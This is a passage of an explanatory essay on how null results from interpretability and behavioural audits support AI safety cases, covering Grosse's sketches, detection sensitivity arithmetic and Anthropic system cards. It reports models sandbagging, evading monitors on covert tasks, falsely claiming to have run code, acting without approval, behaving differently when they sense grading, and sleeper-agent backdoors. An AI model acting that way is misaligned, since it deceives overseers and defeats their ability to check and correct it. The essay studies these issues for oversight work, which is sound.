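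Amodei doesn't trust behaviour alone to reveal deceit. He compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which isn't necessarily useless but is obviously unreliable. He says Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he would bet strongly on a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years. But he believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them. He thought it too early for the law to require diagnostic scans, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

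Anthropic's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems, which sets a target for sensitivity. If "most" means 80% and the scan never raises a false alarm, a clean scan would lower a 10% prior probability of a problem to 2.2%. With 95% sensitivity, the probability would fall to about 0.6%. Both results would be large improvements on the searches measured so far, and many companies would act on them. But neither probability would be low enough for a harm whose risk must stay below one in a thousand.

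Other interpretability researchers, some of whom once shared this hope, now doubt that any known approach will become highly reliable. They accept that a deceptive model could pass behavioural tests, but they think people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard than those tests. The main difficulty is proving that a mechanism is absent. A team that finds no deception circuit can't easily tell whether it missed one, or whether it needs to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule one out. These researchers still want interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because it may catch what other methods miss and even an imperfect safeguard makes deception riskier for the model.

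The two camps differ mainly in their forecasts. Amodei expects sensitivity to rise a great deal, while the doubters think superposition and surrogate errors will keep it low unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. The sensitivities measured so far favour the doubters, but the tools are changing quickly.

Those measurements may also undervalue internal evidence. Companies put far more work into shaping what their commercial models say than researchers put into the models they build for tests. A commercial model may therefore have learned much more thoroughly to give reassuring answers. If so, its behaviour would reveal less than auditing games suggest, and its internals would be worth relatively more.

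### Grosse's sketch of a safety case

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, Grosse (2024) tried to work out how evidence from inside a model could justify releasing it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm. Grosse explains that the cleanest argument for the safety of existing models was that they couldn't cause a catastrophe, and that developers will need another argument once they can't rule out that a model could cause one.

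The first of the three sketches relies on interpretability. The developers use sparse autoencoders or similar methods to find two kinds of features. High-concern features, such as one for intending to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in ordinary use. Medium-concern features, such as one for deception, are a problem only in certain contexts.

The developers then test their tools by changing certain features to see whether the model behaves differently when it classifies its situation as a test, and by holding contests in which one team builds a misaligned model and another tries to detect it. After release, they monitor the features. Under the rule Goldowsky-Dill quotes in a short commentary, the developers discontinue the model and return to a weaker one if the high-concern features are active more than a handful of times, inside or outside the company.

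The conclusion is that the model could not commit sabotage or undermine oversight without triggering the monitoring. In outline, the argument is:

1. Whenever the model commits sabotage, a monitored feature is active.
2. No monitored feature has been active.
3. Therefore the model has not committed sabotage.

The argument is valid, and the developers can observe whether the second premise is true. The first premise is a universal claim, the kind that surrogates struggle to support. Most of the evidence for it would come from interventions on models deliberately built to misbehave. If suppressing a feature stops the sabotage in those models, the feature was necessary for sabotage in them. Critics of the sketch replied that some other combination of features might produce sabotage in the real model, and that more capable models would probably have more ways to produce it.

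Suppose researchers found, without much tuning on the test cases, a single feature that was necessary for every case of sabotage across a varied and realistic set of test models. One sympathetic reader estimated that this feature would have a better than 80% chance of catching any particular sabotage attempt by the real model. If the company shut the model down after catching it, this would cut the risk to less than a fifth of its original level, a substantial benefit. However, the reader doubted that anyone would find such a feature.

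Goldowsky-Dill asks how the developers would find high-concern features, since a dictionary learns only features that are active somewhere in its training data. In reply, a proponent of the sketch agrees that this is an open problem and may not be solvable, and suggests that a rule might combine several features. For example, it might raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and no active feature indicates that the thought belongs to a fictional character.

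Realistic test models can also be hard to build. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers can build convincing models with poisoned training data, but that convincing models of scheming (secretly working against the developers) are much harder to make. One alternative is to catch the first real model that schemes and study it, which Goldowsky-Dill calls a risky game.

The monitoring rule also leaves very little room for false alarms. Suppose the coding agent handles ten million sessions, and a high-concern feature activates by accident in one session in a million. Those ten false activations are more than a handful, so the company would have to withdraw a harmless agent. It could raise the threshold for counting the feature as active, but then it would miss more real cases.

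Grosse acknowledges in the sketch that reliable high-concern features are difficult to identify, that features may not cleanly separate harmful contexts from harmless ones, and that the test models may not resemble models with real misalignment. The document states that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". All three sketches also assume that developers will avoid training on the features their safety case needs, because optimising a model against a detector makes that detector's null results weaker evidence.

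The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise sees interpretability in a safety case as a detector whose accuracy needs evidence from a red team (people who try to defeat it) or another source. It warned against expecting high confidence from the 2024 safety case sketches.

Grosse's second sketch assumes that the model may be deceptive and limits where it can work and what it can do before somebody notices, so it doesn't need a null result. The company could apply this to its coding agent by treating every report as possibly false and rerunning the tests automatically. A false report would then do little harm, even if nobody found the mechanism behind it.

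### What developers now claim

Anthropic has since published similar assessments of its own models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot, which covered Claude Opus 4. The pilot took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. It found that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. Arguing that a model is unable to cause catastrophic harm was therefore no longer enough, as Grosse had expected.

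The wording of null results varies. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic states that it does not believe the model has dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage, and rates the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the developer's tests of the model, states that it shows "no new concerning alignment properties". The first statement is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, and the second is a comparison with earlier models. Neither is presented as proof of absence, but a hurried reader could take the second to mean that the model has no such properties.

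Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, comes closer to the wording that Barez and colleagues recommend because it ties its null result to a method. It reports that "our monitoring did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test), overtly malicious actions, or long-term strategic deception.

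The card also contains some evidence about how much monitoring can miss. In one test, the model tried to complete covert tasks without a monitor noticing. With the prompts that worked best, it succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended thinking and 13.9% with it. Anthropic treats the model's skill at covert tasks, and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

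Anthropic checked for sandbagging separately, in an audit it calls lightweight, using transcripts rather than the model's internals. A grader model scored 500 sampled transcripts from tests of chemical and biological abilities and 300 from tests of hacking, and gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader never misses a case, finding none in 500 transcripts shows with 95% confidence that sandbagging occurs in fewer than about 0.6% of such transcripts, and finding none in 300 gives a limit of about 1%. If the grader misses half the cases, both limits double.

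The same card describes an internal analysis with a natural language autoencoder, the surrogate that turns activations into English phrases. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts, looking for places where the internal descriptions differed from what the model had written or went beyond it. Claude grouped the results, and people reviewed them. The many findings included transcripts in which the model appeared to represent internally that it had invented something, and others in which it took an action nobody had asked for while representing the user as having approved it.

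One case closely resembles the coding agent's false reports. The model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code in that session. The autoencoders' internal descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript alone proves that the claim was false. The descriptions suggest that the model knew it was false, but this needs a separate check because such descriptions can be only partly true.

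Anthropic concludes that none of these patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern. This conclusion is about how serious the findings are, and it provides only limited evidence that dangerous mechanisms are absent. The investigator worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it had little chance of finding a mechanism that had never produced suspicious behaviour. Most of the transcripts, and all of the activations, came from an early snapshot of the model rather than the released version.

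The analysis was also a check on the rest of the assessment, and the company's overall argument doesn't rest on it alone. The company argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August 2026 risk report, the last of these claims rests on four converging sub-claims. The commentary adds that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect.

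A broad search can find nothing and still miss concerning behaviour, as Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview shows. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of that model's card, a team from alignment, interpretability and security spent 24 hours on about a dozen parallel assessments before the model became available in the company's own agentic tools. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. The team's finding about goals may still be correct, but it did not establish that the model had no worrying habits.

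Evidence from behaviour, rather than interpretability, also led Anthropic to change its overall risk rating. In August 2026, after disclosing that its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but the incidents had made it less certain.

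In September the company published an assessment of four of these incidents and reported no attempt at concealment. Transcripts and logs can support that conclusion about what the models did and wrote. Determining whether the models represented an intention to hide something would require analyzing their activations with a method whose chance of detecting such an intention is known. Without that analysis, the finding covers only the models' conduct in four cases and doesn't show that they lack a mechanism for concealment.

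Other developers have given outsiders less information. In *GPT 5.5*, TheZvi notes that OpenAI's card for that model was far shorter than Anthropic's cards. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.5*, TheZvi complains that Google gave only a brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro and withheld many of the results, and that Anthropic sometimes does this too. Both OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. If a developer mentions a test without its method or its results, readers can't tell how likely the test was to find a problem, so they can treat it as at best a null result of unknown sensitivity.

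### The cost of a false alarm and of a miss

How low the probability of a mechanism must be before release depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let D be the cost of holding the agent back, including the work that customers go without. Let M be the expected harm from releasing an agent that has the mechanism, and p the probability that it has one. If holding the agent back prevents the harm entirely, release is the cheaper choice when

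pM < D, which means p < D/M

Suppose D is $1 million and M is $20 million. The company should then release the agent only if p is below 5%, so with a prior of 10% it should wait. A null result from a search with 58% sensitivity and no false alarms lowers p to about 4.5%, just under the limit. If M is $50 million, the limit is 2% and the same null result is too weak. If M is $5 million, the limit is 20% and the company could have released the agent without searching. With this prior, the search can change the decision only when a miss costs between 10 and about 22 times as much as a delay.

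Monitoring raises the limit on p because it lowers M. If automatic checks catch 80% of the false reports before anybody relies on them, an M of $50 million falls to $10 million and the limit rises from 2% to 10%. A null result that leaves p at 4.5% is then enough to justify deployment, provided the monitoring is cheap. So a null result of measured sensitivity can often justify deployment with monitoring when it can't justify deployment without it. This agent also reports honestly when it detects signs of a checker, so visible monitoring might suppress its false reports while the monitoring lasts.

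The company also loses D whenever a false alarm leads it to hold back a harmless agent, and staff who have chased many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. But before release, a false alarm is usually easier to correct than a miss, because a re-test can expose it. Barez and colleagues accordingly list recall, another name for sensitivity, as a priority for tools that audit models.

They also warn against waiting for complete understanding, because delaying a release postpones the system's benefits and the feedback that might improve safety research. They would generally let developers deploy after meeting rigorously defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. In the formula, M is small enough for most services that imperfect evidence is sufficient. If M is a thousand times D, p has to fall below 0.1%, which requires the sensitivity of about 99% calculated earlier.

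### Null results beside behavioural evidence

A null result from a surrogate is most useful when it covers cases that behavioural tests would miss. Suppose a behavioural audit detects 60% of the mechanisms the company fears, a search using the surrogate detects 40%, and neither raises false alarms. If the prior probability that the model contains such a mechanism is 10%, a null result from the audit alone lowers it to 4.3%. If the two methods miss mechanisms independently, both miss 24% of them, and two null results lower the probability to 2.6%. But if the surrogate search finds only mechanisms that the audit would have found anyway, the probability stays at 4.3%.

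Behavioural tests and surrogates may fail in different cases, because a model can pass a behavioural test by recognising it, and a surrogate may miss a mechanism whose features are rare. Barez and colleagues cite work on sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger is present. Standard behavioural tests missed the hidden behaviour, but other researchers could detect it from the models' activations.

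The methods are less independent when one is used to select cases for the other, as when an internal analysis examines only transcripts that behavioural monitoring has flagged. Their results may also agree because of shared assumptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic card, raises this concern because the card's evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they evaluated. The critique argues that some verdicts were stated more confidently than the methods warranted, not that the model was unsafe.

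Internal evidence can also change how strongly a behavioural result supports a safety conclusion. In one of the conversations Anthropic analysed, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It declined to make major decisions for the user and encouraged the user to turn to friends, family and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the internal descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". If those descriptions are right, the model's good conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real person.

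The company could look for the same thing in its coding agent. Suppose the agent honestly reports every failed test in a thousand behavioural trials. If a feature that tracks the presence of a checker was active in all of them, the trials never tested whether the agent misreports when it detects no checker. If the feature was inactive in 400 trials, and investigators have confirmed in the agent itself that the feature tracks a checker's presence, those 400 honest reports are much better evidence that the agent doesn't have this habit.
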